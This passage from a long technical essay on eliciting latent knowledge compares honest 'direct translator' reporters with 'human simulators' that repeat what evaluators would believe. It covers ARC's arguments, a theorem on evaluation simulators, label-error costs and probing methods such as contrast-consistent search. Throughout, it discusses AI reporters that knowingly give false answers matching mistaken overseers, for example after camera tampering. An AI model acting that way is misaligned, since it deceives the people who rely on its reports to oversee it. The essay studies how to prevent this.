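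This makes ELK more likely to be solvable. If translation could take a million times as much compute as prediction, an honest reporter would be impractical and the problem would be hopeless. If it takes only a small fraction as much, training a predictor and a translator together might be little harder than training the predictor alone.

Training isn't more likely to choose the translator just because the translator takes a small fraction of the predictor's computation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human simulator always takes a trillion operations to answer a question, and the translator always takes 0.1% as many operations as the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 trillion operations, the translator takes 100 billion, which is fewer than the simulator. If the predictor takes a billion billion, the translator takes a thousand trillion, a thousand times as many as the simulator.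 The simulator's computation doesn't grow with the predictor's, so the simulator eventually takes less computation than the translator.

ARC's reply also concerns computation, whereas a complexity penalty concerns length. The Game of Life predictor's rules fit in a few lines, but running it takes a huge amount of computation. Its translator needs a dictionary of patterns that can be far longer than the rules. ARC listed a very large predictor with a description shorter than the human net among its difficulties. So limiting the translator's computation relative to the predictor's would not automatically limit the translator's length.

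The optimistic argument needs a stronger condition than ARC's limit. The length of each definition must stay under a fixed bound as predictors grow, and that bound must be low enough to keep the translator below h.

### An impossibility theorem

Christiano and colleagues argued informally, considering one imagined world at a time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves that a broad class of training strategies cannot guarantee honesty. It assumes that the AI and its environment have the same set of variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. So if the theorem counted against a preference for simple reporters, it would do so even where the AI's concepts match ours perfectly.

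They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for decisions and one for the utility, or reward, that training is meant to maximise. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. A variable is observable to someone who sees it directly and latent to someone who doesn't.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision is the answer. Sunshine affects these measurements but is not in the report. The developers see the same report, so sunshine is latent for them too. A reward can depend only on what they observe, so they can reward the AI for giving the right temperature but not for being right about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

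Friedl and colleagues define an agent by how it behaves under distributional shifts, which are changes in conditions. In their example, the temperature averages 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C in one region, and 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C in a hotter one. The agent is a function that takes each possible shift and returns a policy, a rule for choosing answers. It is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every shift. For example, the wind gauge might jam and always show no wind. If a robustly capable agent learns of this and its reward depends on the actual wind, it will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements and its prior knowledge.

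An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Written out, the answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value y′, where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% success rate will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. So will a referee who wrongly believes that perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes, and therefore ignores them.

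Friedl and colleagues then show that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and the agent is sufficiently capable. Using an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, they show that the errors in the agent's probabilities shrink at least in proportion to the reward it loses by acting imperfectly. Once these errors are below one half, the agent gives the correct value more probability than any other, so its best guess is right. This holds for almost all environments where the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward, and where the best policy depends on the conditions.

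Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem to be a way to train honesty. The trouble comes from whoever decides which answers are correct. Friedl and colleagues call this the evaluator, and they call an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept an evaluation simulator. The human simulator is one example. They prove that such an agent can emerge even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training, provided that it would make one under some shift that training doesn't include. The proof compares two rewards:

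- U is 1 when the answer is the most probable value given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ is 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise.

During training, the evaluator's verdict is always correct, so the same policies maximize both U, the reward for correct answers, and Ũ, the reward for matching the evaluator. An agent that maximizes Ũ under every shift, including shifts outside training, therefore also maximizes U throughout training and counts as robustly capable there. Under the shift where the evaluator makes a mistake, this agent repeats the mistake even though it knows the correct answer. If the training strategy does not favor some agents that are robustly capable in training over others, it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

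The jammed wind gauge illustrates the proof. Suppose the evaluator always believes the gauge, and the gauge works throughout training. An honest agent, which reports the actual wind, and an evaluation simulator, which reports what the evaluator believes about the wind, both get every training question right. Later the gauge jams at zero, and the agents learn this but the evaluator does not. On a windy day, the honest agent then reports wind and the evaluation simulator reports none.

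### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends heavily on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If the developers cannot rule out the evaluation simulator, it isn't surprising that they might get it. The substantive part of the proof shows that perfect feedback is not enough to rule the simulator out.

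If the developers knew that training always found the shortest reporter that fit the data, and that the direct translator was shorter than the human simulator, they would know that training would not produce the simulator, so their strategy would not be indifferent. If the simulator were shorter, the strategy would still not be indifferent, but it would reliably produce the wrong reporter. The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, so it neither supports nor refutes the argument from simplicity.

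Friedl and colleagues do not discuss whether training favours simple agents. Their definition of a training strategy does include the training algorithm, and they note that developers can modify the architecture and how they optimise it. But their only example of a strategy that isn't indifferent is training until the agent passes some capability threshold, which both the honest agent and the evaluation simulator would pass. They also define agents entirely by what they do under each shift. This leaves out how an agent computes its answers and what it can reuse from a predictor, so the description length given the predictor is not part of their account.

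They summarise the result as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. This summary is easy to read too broadly. Ordinary training with gradient descent scores a network only on its outputs, but it may find some networks much more readily than others that score equally well. If developers understood this tendency well enough to rule out the simulator, the theorem would no longer apply, even though the feedback still depended only on behaviour.

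The theorem also doesn't show how large the risk is. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would still fail to guarantee honesty. Requiring a guarantee is sensible for a single agent that could do irreversible harm, but the lack of one is no reason to think that training is likely to produce the evaluation simulator.

Shared concepts do not guarantee honest reporting. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the environment have the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them, yet the evaluation simulator remains possible. Someone who expects natural abstraction to produce honesty therefore has to explain why training would favour the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues list ontology mismatch as a problem for future work, and they suggest that it may even make honesty hard to define, since it is unclear how an agent could honestly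 report a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model.

### The premise that natural abstraction denies

The natural abstraction hypothesis conflicts with one part of ARC's argument in particular. Christiano and colleagues consider a proposal in which people adopt whatever changes to their own net would let them predict best, in order to understand what the predictor understands. Ideally, these changes would add, say, a better account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The breaker replies that the best net might contain none of the familiar nodes. Or the nodes might keep their names but change in meaning, which could be worse if nobody noticed.

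Someone who accepts natural abstraction would say that this cannot happen to concepts like "diamond", because a good predictor needs them as much as we do. Mismatches for such concepts then could not be arbitrarily severe, and c(n) would stop growing. The rest of ARC's picture could still be true. A predictor could have information that people lack, including about ways to tamper with a camera that no person would understand, and the human net could be much smaller than the predictor's.

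ARC would not want to depend on this. Christiano and colleagues observe that people who are optimistic about alignment often seem to assume that ELK will be easy in practice and that ARC's mismatches will never come up. They don't claim to have refuted this assumption, but they say they don't know enough to be confident, and that optimistic stories about familiar AI thinking "may be lacking in imagination". A method that worked in the worst case would protect us even if those stories were false. If we relied on natural abstraction instead, we would be safe only while the hypothesis held, and we might not discover that it had failed until after a capable system had deceived us.

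That is a good reason to look for a worst-case method, but it doesn't show that one exists. At the time of the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%. If it isn't, any workable method will have to rely on some fact about the predictors people actually build, and shared concepts are a reasonable candidate. ARC notes that the situations it imagines may or may not come up in practice. An engineer working with a particular predictor could therefore accept the breaker's argument and still use a complexity penalty, if there were good evidence that the predictor had a simple variable for the diamond and that the human simulator would take more bits to describe than the translator.

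## The view that shared concepts shorten the human simulator too

Shared concepts could shorten the human simulator as well as the direct translator. People are part of the world, so a predictor that shares our concepts may also have a good model of how we apply them, and the simulator could use that model instead of containing its own. Training might then do little to favor the direct translator over the simulator.

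### Two concepts of a tree

Gao argues this in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* with the example of a predictor whose environment contains a person who often decides whether things are trees. The person's procedure takes in what they see and returns "tree" or "not a tree". Because they use it often, a variable for its output will help the predictor forecast what they do next. The procedure can be wrong, since someone who knows little biology may take a good fake for a real tree, and an accurate predictor has to forecast that mistake.

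In another sense, the person is trying to pick out actual trees. They would endorse some ways of improving their judgement, such as studying a biology textbook, so one could define "actually a tree" as whatever they would conclude after all such study. Gao notes that this concept may not be well defined, because the process might never settle on an answer, might settle on a wrong one, or might take far too long. Even if the concept is well defined, it is much less useful for predicting the person, who acts on their current judgement. For example, a gardener who mistakes a plastic tree for a real one will water it.

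The trouble with ideal inquiry matters less for plain questions, such as whether a thief has taken the diamond, and tracking the diamond is useful for prediction in its own right. So Gao's argument is consistent with the predictor having a variable for the truth, but it implies that the predictor probably also has one for what people will think, and that this second variable may be as easy to find as the first.

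Gao describes a possible superhuman system in which most circuits form a best guess about the world in unfamiliar terms, and others predict people using more humanlike terms. The network would then contain the human concept of a tree, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but in the part that models our judgements. A researcher who searched for the variable that best matched our use of the word "tree" could find that concept and end up with a human simulator. Gao also allows that the best-guess circuits might predict people well enough without a separate part. In that case, he expects a sufficiently large reporter to eventually contain its own human simulator.

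Asking a language model in plain English for what is *actually* a tree doesn't help either. The model still has to connect the phrase to something inside itself, and Gao says that relying on its grasp of language "just passes the buck". He used to hope that language models would learn human values from human writing, so that people would only have to point to those values. He gave up this hope for the same reason. The text mostly reflects the procedures people actually follow, including their mistakes.

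A reader objected that future models will learn from acting in the world as well as from text, so a model that people reward for cutting down a tree when asked would surely have to learn which things in the world their words refer to. Gao replied that the reward still comes from the same fallible procedure, which a papier-mâché tree could fool. Another reader suggested that the fallible concept might be good enough for an AI that only has to be honest and help build its successor, as long as nobody optimises very hard. Gao found this plausible and said he was thinking of extremely superhuman systems. The SmartVault does optimise hard, however, and its search favours plans that people misjudge.

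### From supplying a human model to pointing at one

How much the simulator gains from reuse depends on what the predictor has had to learn. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano warns that an AI that already predicts people can reuse that ability to produce the answers they would give, but may have to learn a new one to put its own conclusions into words.

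The table uses invented figures to compare two predictors. The reporter answers one fixed question, whether the diamond is in the room, and the translator must define two concepts of 500 bits each. The table leaves out anything both reporters need.

| | Predictor of physical scenes, with no model of people | Language model, with a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 bits for two definitions | 1,000 bits for two definitions |
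| Human simulator | 100,000 bits for a human model and inference, plus 50 to locate the footage | 50 bits to locate the human model, plus 1,850 to give it the case and read out its answer |
| Translator's advantage | 99,050 bits | 900 bits |

With the first predictor, the translator could be a hundred times as long and still be shorter than the simulator. With the second, it is longer than the simulator once the definitions take more than 950 bits each. Better shared concepts would help only up to a point, because the translator can be shorter by at most the simulator's whole length. Even if both definitions took no bits, the translator would be 1,900 bits shorter with the language model.

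Under other figures, the simulator is shorter. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano imagines a trillion-bit model of the world, to which an honest reporter adds 10,000 bits and a simulator only 1,000. His honest reporter is longer partly because it needs rules for putting everything in the world model into words, so that it can answer any question in ordinary language, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The simulator only needs to point to the part of the world model that represents what people will enter as training data. If somebody blackmails Alice tomorrow and conceals it well, only the honest reporter mentions the blackmail.

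This reverses the intuition behind the complexity penalty, which was that a few definitions should take fewer bits than a whole human model. Both can be right, because the human model is part of the simulator in the original intuition and part of the predictor in Christiano's figures.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, examines the comparison more closely in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He considers a system that draws logical conclusions from a model of the world. To answer a question honestly, a reporter has to convert it into a statement in the system's internal language, check whether it holds, and convert the result back into English. A reporter that imitates people never has to work out what the question means. It can leave the question as a string of characters, look through the system's conclusions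 for one about what a person would say in response to that string, and repeat it.

Hubinger then asks whether the honest reporter gets its extra bits back when the world model includes people. He thinks it very plausibly does, because a model of people has to contain a great deal of information about language, and the honest reporter can reuse this. The two reporters would then be about equally long. But he describes two situations in which the honest reporter would remain at a disadvantage:

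- The world model may represent people as collections of neurons. It would then predict what they say without containing any readable account of what their words mean.
- The world model may contain a readable account that includes people's mistakes. The simplest way to reuse it would be to copy it whole, and the supposedly honest reporter would then make the same mistakes as the simulator.

Natural abstraction makes the first situation less likely. A predictor that shares our concepts would probably model a person as someone with beliefs about diamonds and thieves, and the translator could reuse parts of that model. Natural abstraction has much less effect on the second situation, because an accurate model of how people use the word "diamond" has to include the times they apply it to glass.

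Shared concepts might shorten something like the simulator even when the predictor has no model of people. Suppose the physical predictor describes a room in the terms people use. A reporter could withhold the action sequence, make the predictor infer the scene again from the footage alone, and read off the variable for the diamond. The reporter would need instructions for rerunning the predictor, but no human model. Its answers would match people's wherever the footage shows what happened, but would be wrong after tampering that leaves no visible trace. It would use visual clues that people overlook, so it isn't exactly a human simulator, but it would fail the vault's owner in the same way. It would work only if the predictor could interpret footage without being given the actions.

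Christiano and colleagues say the reporter would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of humans if the two were trained together. They did not make this their main counterexample, because a method that only prevented this reuse would still allow the reporter to learn its own model of humans, and for a large enough predictor even that could be simpler than honest translation. They also doubt that the predictor's model of humans could make ELK easier, because they expect attempts to exploit it to lead researchers back to the case where the predictor has no such model.

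Someone who accepts natural abstraction has reason to rank these threats differently and worry more about the simulator that borrows its human model. If definitions stay short however large the predictor becomes, a simulator that has to supply its own human model is unlikely to be shorter than the direct translator.

Christiano looked for a way to use the overlap in the translator's favour. Both the translator's definitions and the human model contain information about what words mean, so specifying both pays for that information twice. He proposed to fix the two reporters first, together with the half of the world model that says nothing about how people answer questions. Training would then fill in the other half, keeping only versions in which the two reporters agree on the training data. In his example, only one in 2^10,000 possible human models uses language correctly, so the requirement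 of agreement saves 10,000 bits. Writing N for the length of the world model, the total is

N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000

which equals the cost of the world model with the simulator alone. Christiano doubted that the method could do more than produce this tie. Hubinger found several ways in which it could fail to do even that. One variant requires agreement only on questions that the modelled person should be able to understand. A model of a person who understands nothing meets this requirement at once, so the requirement rules out very little and saves few bits.

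### What label errors cost

When the reporters are nearly equal in length, small errors in the labels can determine which one training finds. Yudkowsky gives an example of how a label is produced in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. A farm grows a strawberry, and one user puts it on a pedestal. A second user sees it, classifies it as a strawberry and presses a button. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the label records the button press, so a perfect model of the labels has to include the second user's psychology. Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about handling this in the AI systems of the time but expecting trouble with sufficiently powerful ones.

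One can calculate how much such errors cost the translator. Suppose that trainers collect n yes-or-no labels and that k of them contain systematic errors. The simulator predicts all n labels correctly. The translator gets k of them wrong, so a complete description of the labels consists of the translator and a list of which k to reverse. There are "n choose k" ways to pick k labels out of n, so the list takes

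log₂(n choose k) bits

If 1% of 10,000 labels are systematic errors, n is 10,000, k is 100, and the list takes about 803 bits. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, it takes about 8,073 bits. The list's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels, while the difference in length between the reporters stays the same.

In the language-model example, the translator starts 900 bits ahead of the simulator. Its lead shrinks to 97 bits after 10,000 labels, and the simulator overtakes it at about 11,200. After 100,000 labels, the translator is more than 7,000 bits behind. With the physical predictor, where the simulator has to supply its own human model, it overtakes the translator only at about 1.2 million labels. Christiano gives no figures but makes the same point, that even a small advantage in fitting the labels dominates if the dataset is large enough.

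The calculation measures errors in bits, adds them up over all the labels and sets λ, the weight on length, to 1. If trainers instead average the loss over the labels and keep the penalty fixed, more data no longer favours the simulator. But the same penalty also discourages the reporter from learning any definition that improves only a small share of its answers, however much data the trainers collect.

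Unpredictable errors favour neither reporter. If people press the wrong button at random on 1% of 10,000 cases, both reporters get those 100 labels wrong and need the same list of exceptions to match them.

Whether an error is predictable depends on the predictor. Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the predictor doesn't represent the hidden chair either, an honest reporter gives the same wrong number, so training doesn't penalize it. If the predictor represents the chair but can't predict that the person will miss it, the simulator has no advantage. The error counts against the translator only when the predictor both represents the chair and can predict the person's mistake. Predictors will meet both conditions more often as they become more capable, so the same dataset can become more dangerous.

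Training could also find a reporter between the honest translator and the full simulator, because systematic errors often follow a simple pattern. Suppose every error in the labels comes from people mistaking a glass copy for the diamond. A reporter could translate honestly but answer "yes" whenever a glass copy is on the pedestal. If this extra rule takes 300 bits, the patched translator takes 1,300 bits and fits every label. At 10,000 labels, the honest translator and its list take 1,803 bits, so a penalty on total length already favours the patched translator. The patched translator would be wrong about glass copies but still honest about other kinds of theft.

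Now suppose that people make ten kinds of mistake, each requiring a 300-bit rule. The patched translator then takes 4,000 bits. With 100,000 labels, the honest translator and its list take about 9,073. For the physical predictor, a full simulator takes over 100,000 bits, so training would choose the patched translator, which has ten blind spots. For the language model, the same imperfect labels would lead training to choose the simulator, which takes only 1,900 bits and repeats whatever people would believe.

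### Labelling only what people can judge

The most direct remedy is to keep errors out of the training data by training only on questions that people answer reliably. Christiano calls this the naive strategy, and says the hope that a model trained this way will report honestly on other questions is common among machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest making the loss more forgiving. To score an answer, the trainers generate an alternative and assign a loss of 1 if people are confident that the answer is clearly worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is then penalized only when people are confident and wrong, not when they are merely unsure. This works badly when answers are probabilities, since people may not be confident that a 10% chance is a worse answer than a 90% chance, even if the diamond does stay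 in the room. ARC proposes having the reporter describe one possible outcome at a time, so that each answer is a definite "yes" or "no", and estimating the probability from many such answers.

They would also train an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. The critic may often persuade people to withhold judgement, as long as enough confident labels remain. Finding these possible errors should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgements, which are the same abilities that make an error dangerous. But a sufficiently capable critic might be able to make people doubt anything, so this remedy relies on other methods to keep the critic honest.

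Careful labelling can remove most or all of the extra penalty on the translator, but it cannot make the translator itself shorter. Even with perfect labels, training would still favour the simulator on Christiano's figures, which are 10,000 bits for the translator and 1,000 for the simulator. Careful labelling also leaves out the cases that people find hard to judge, where an honest answer is most likely to differ from a human's answer.

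### Tolerating a few errors

Christiano and colleagues mostly set data errors aside because they expected that if training would produce the direct translator with perfect labels, it would also do so with slightly imperfect ones. They could not say how much error would be tolerable before knowing why training would favor the translator.

For the example where the translator is 900 bits shorter, the table shows the largest number of systematic errors that can be listed in 900 bits.

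| Labels | Errors the translator can afford | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 114 | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 58 | 0.006% |
| 1 billion | 34 | 0.0000034% |

The tolerable number of systematic errors falls as the dataset grows, because each item on the list has to identify one label among more. For a billion labels, the limit is 34. Christiano and colleagues mention a target of about one error in a billion. They think realistic care might achieve this, but that taking so much care over every label could be too expensive.

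Using fewer labels would relax the requirement. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, ARC says it could clearly tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But the obvious way to learn from fewer examples is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, which could make it easier for the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of humans. The translator is also complex in the cases ARC worries about most, so learning it may take a lot of data.

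Another option is to find the harmful labels afterwards. Trainers could set aside some situations in which the two reporters would disagree, and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a network's later answers. If a few labels caused the simulator's answers, the trainers could discard or recheck them. This looks promising for a handful of mistakes in a large dataset. It would be harder with 1,000 errors of the same kind among 100,000 labels, because no single error would have enough influence to stand out.

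### Making the truth cheaper to report

The remaining remedy is to look for conditions in which reporting the truth takes fewer bits than reporting what people think is true. Gao, for example, hopes that reporting the predictor's best guess might become the simpler option.

Christiano suggests making people's answers harder to imitate. Alongside the ordinary labels, trainers would use labels from a more elaborate process that combines camera records, answers from many people and help from AI systems. They would include some cases where this process catches an ordinary labeller's mistake. A reporter that simulates the ordinary labeller gets those cases wrong. If there are 100 of them among 10,000 labels, it needs a list of exceptions about 803 bits long, as the honest translator did when the ordinary labels contained that many mistakes.

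Training could still find a reporter that simulates the elaborate process. Christiano supposes that this would take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. He expects the simulation to be harder partly because the process uses AI systems, and a model cannot easily simulate another model as large as itself. But 2,000 bits is far less than the 10,000 he allows for the honest reporter, so he needs the earlier scheme, in which the definitions save as many bits as they add, to close the gap. He calls the combined assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

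Trainers could also choose a predictor whose task doesn't require modeling people, such as forecasting only how objects move around an empty warehouse. In the earlier example, this gave the translator an advantage of 99,050 bits, and it would keep a few kinds of label error from leading to full imitation. A rule for a single common mistake could still be short. The predictor would also be of limited use to the vault's owner, because forecasting what a thief will do requires a model of the thief's beliefs, including those about the guards.

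## The view that concepts should be located without human labels

Trainers who fit a reporter to human answers always risk rewarding it for imitating people. They could instead search the predictor for the concept they want. If the diamond is a natural abstraction, it should have statistical properties that identify it, and searching for those properties would not require anyone to judge whether the diamond is in the vault. Shared concepts would then make the truth easy to find, whether the direct translator or the human imitator is shorter.

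### The diamond as a summary of the video

Wentworth applies this idea to the SmartVault in *What Does the Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK*. He treats the predictor as a probability distribution, P[observations | actions], and looks for abstractions within it. Any abstractions found this way are the predictor's own, even if its forecasts are wrong.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the frames of the video. They are correlated because they show the same room. Wentworth looks for a summary F(X) that contains less information than the frames and makes most of them approximately independent once F is known. Someone who knows F then learns almost nothing about most frames by looking at another one. F therefore has to include whatever is visible in many frames, such as the walls, the look of the diamond and any tiny flaw in it. It leaves out a detail that appears only in frames 192 and 193.

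The same reasoning applies within a frame. One can infer the lighting of the whole room from a few patches of wall, so the lighting is an abstraction, and so are the diamond's position and orientation. The diamond's positions in two successive frames also help to predict its position in the next, so the rule for how it moves is an abstraction too, and one could estimate it from many sets of three frames.

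Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen that shows a simulated diamond. Wentworth argues that unless the simulation is perfect, the image is a different abstraction from the real stone, and that small flaws show this. If a flaw in the early frames gives the predictor no evidence about the later ones, the two apparent diamonds are different objects, even if no viewer notices anything wrong with the picture. For example, the predictor might assign a 10% chance to a scratch on a certain facet. If the camera keeps showing the same stone, seeing the scratch early could raise the chance of seeing it later to 95%. If the later frames show a stock picture, the chance stays at 10%.

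A thief who plays back a recording of the real diamond would defeat this test, because the recording shows every scratch. More generally, if two plans give every possible video the same probability, their frames have the same summary, wherever the diamond is. Telling the plans apart would then require something other than the footage, such as the predictor's model of how things move.

### Hidden facts and tangled objects

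Once the screen is up, the predictor only has to forecast what the screen will show. Wentworth warns that an efficient predictor might never compute whether the diamond is still behind the screen. On ARC's account, a predictor knows only what it uses to predict, so this one would have no knowledge of the diamond to elicit, even though the owner would still want to know whether the diamond is there.

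Wentworth suggests extracting the predictor's rules of motion and running them forward. In the simplest case, an object moving at constant velocity satisfies

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

where xₜ is its position at time t. Anyone with this rule and the last two visible positions can calculate where the object goes next, even if the predictor does not. A theft is much harder to run forward, because the calculation also needs rules for what the thief does.

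Another gap is that F is a single summary that does not separate the diamond from the wall or the lighting. Wentworth hoped to separate them by resampling, which means repeatedly redrawing each variable from its probability distribution given the others. Information that many variables share survives this longer. Redrawing the diamond's pixels more often than the rest should make information about the diamond fade faster than information about the wall. He had not worked out the mathematics, and he did not offer the account as a complete ELK strategy.

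Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems on natural latents help somewhat with the separation because they concern a single hidden variable for a given choice of observed parts. One could apply them only to the patches of the video that show the diamond, but someone still has to choose those patches.

The 2025 update to *The Plan*, a research agenda on natural abstraction, describes two lines of work. In the "territory-first" line, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions fit them. Energy, particle count and volume suit an ideal gas, for example, because chaos quickly wipes out all other information. In the "mind-first" line, researchers train a network on data from real physical systems, ideally images or video, and study how the network represents them. This could show whether a video predictor has separate variables for separate objects and tracks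 them when they are hidden. Both are research directions rather than procedures for finding the diamond in a trained predictor.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

Other researchers have searched for the concept of truth instead of concepts of particular objects. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

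For each yes-or-no question q, they write one statement that answers "yes", x⁺, and one that answers "no", x⁻. A language model turns each statement into a list of internal numbers, called activations. The most obvious difference between the two lists comes from the final word, so Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and likewise for "no". They then train a probe, a small function that reads the activations and gives the probability p that a statement is true. Its loss on each question is

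[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, stops the probe from outputting 50% for everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

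The loss does not determine which side is "true", since a probe that gets every answer backwards can do equally well. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, though they also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) also used labels to make this choice.

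Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that each option came up equally often, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so this is weak evidence that CCS finds knowledge that a model's answers conceal.

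### Burns's argument that few features resemble truth

Burns argued separately in 2022 that this kind of search could work for models that know more than people do. He guessed that the language models of the time had one truth-like feature, which roughly matched what a human would say is true. He thought a superhuman model would probably also have a feature for what is actually true, and that CCS might find either one.

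But Burns expected such truth-like features to be few, because a model has little reason to work out what Bill Gates would think of every statement it reads. Researchers could therefore list the features by running the search repeatedly, each time looking for one uncorrelated with those already found. Choosing from a list of m features takes log₂ m bits. He imagined that one to three bits would be enough, and thought the problem would be mostly solved even if it took ten, which can distinguish 1,024 features.

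If this worked, each reporter would consist of the same search program and a number identifying which feature to use, so Δ would be close to zero however complicated the concepts were. Length would then favour neither the human simulator nor the direct translator, and the trainers would need some other reason to pick one feature over another.

Burns proposed using confidence to tell the feature for truth from the feature for human opinion. On a question that the model can answer and people cannot, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for truth should be near 0% or 100%. The CCS loss already favours the truth feature on such questions, because the loss is 0.25 for an answer of 50% and zero for a confident, consistent answer.

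But one reader objected that a model's simulation of people may also be confident when it is wrong. A viewer who sees perfect footage from the SmartVault is sure that the diamond is there, even if it is not, so human opinion and truth would both have a loss of zero. Burns could reply that researchers need to identify the right feature only once, using questions that people know they cannot answer, and can then apply it to the vault. This would rule out ordinary human opinion, but not the opinions of a zealot, who is confident about unanswered questions too.

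Language models may well represent the views of zealots. In *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* (2022), Huben points out that these models are very good at role-play, and expects there could be hundreds of truth-like features, including superhuman versions of many political outlooks. Nine bits would be enough to pick out one of 500 features, but labels on easy questions supply few of those bits, because most outlooks agree about whether cats are mammals.

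### Features that satisfy the loss without being true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can give p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and every one has a loss of 0.

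They also showed that, with a corrected loss that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically, one can turn any probe into a probe with any other set of answers without changing its loss. To change an answer, one replaces each of the two probabilities p with 1 − p. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum is still 0.1 away from 1.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a simple probe can express them or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice, using positive and negative film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, after the review and the proposed answer, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. Many of the CCS probes detected which word had been added, as did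 two standard methods that look for the main pattern of variation or for clusters in the activations.

Another experiment comes closer to the problem of the two reporters. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the methods' probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking anyone's beliefs.

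A subtler version left out Alice's opinion on the question at hand. Instead, earlier examples showed her classifying texts by topic correctly, except for those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers for companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

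Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. They expect the problem to persist for methods with stricter consistency requirements, because a model of someone else's beliefs will be consistent too. They also reject Burns's claim that truth-like features are few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different cultures, political groups and famous people believe.

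### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the pretrained model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. Counting contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as labelling everything "true".

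The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled correct. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

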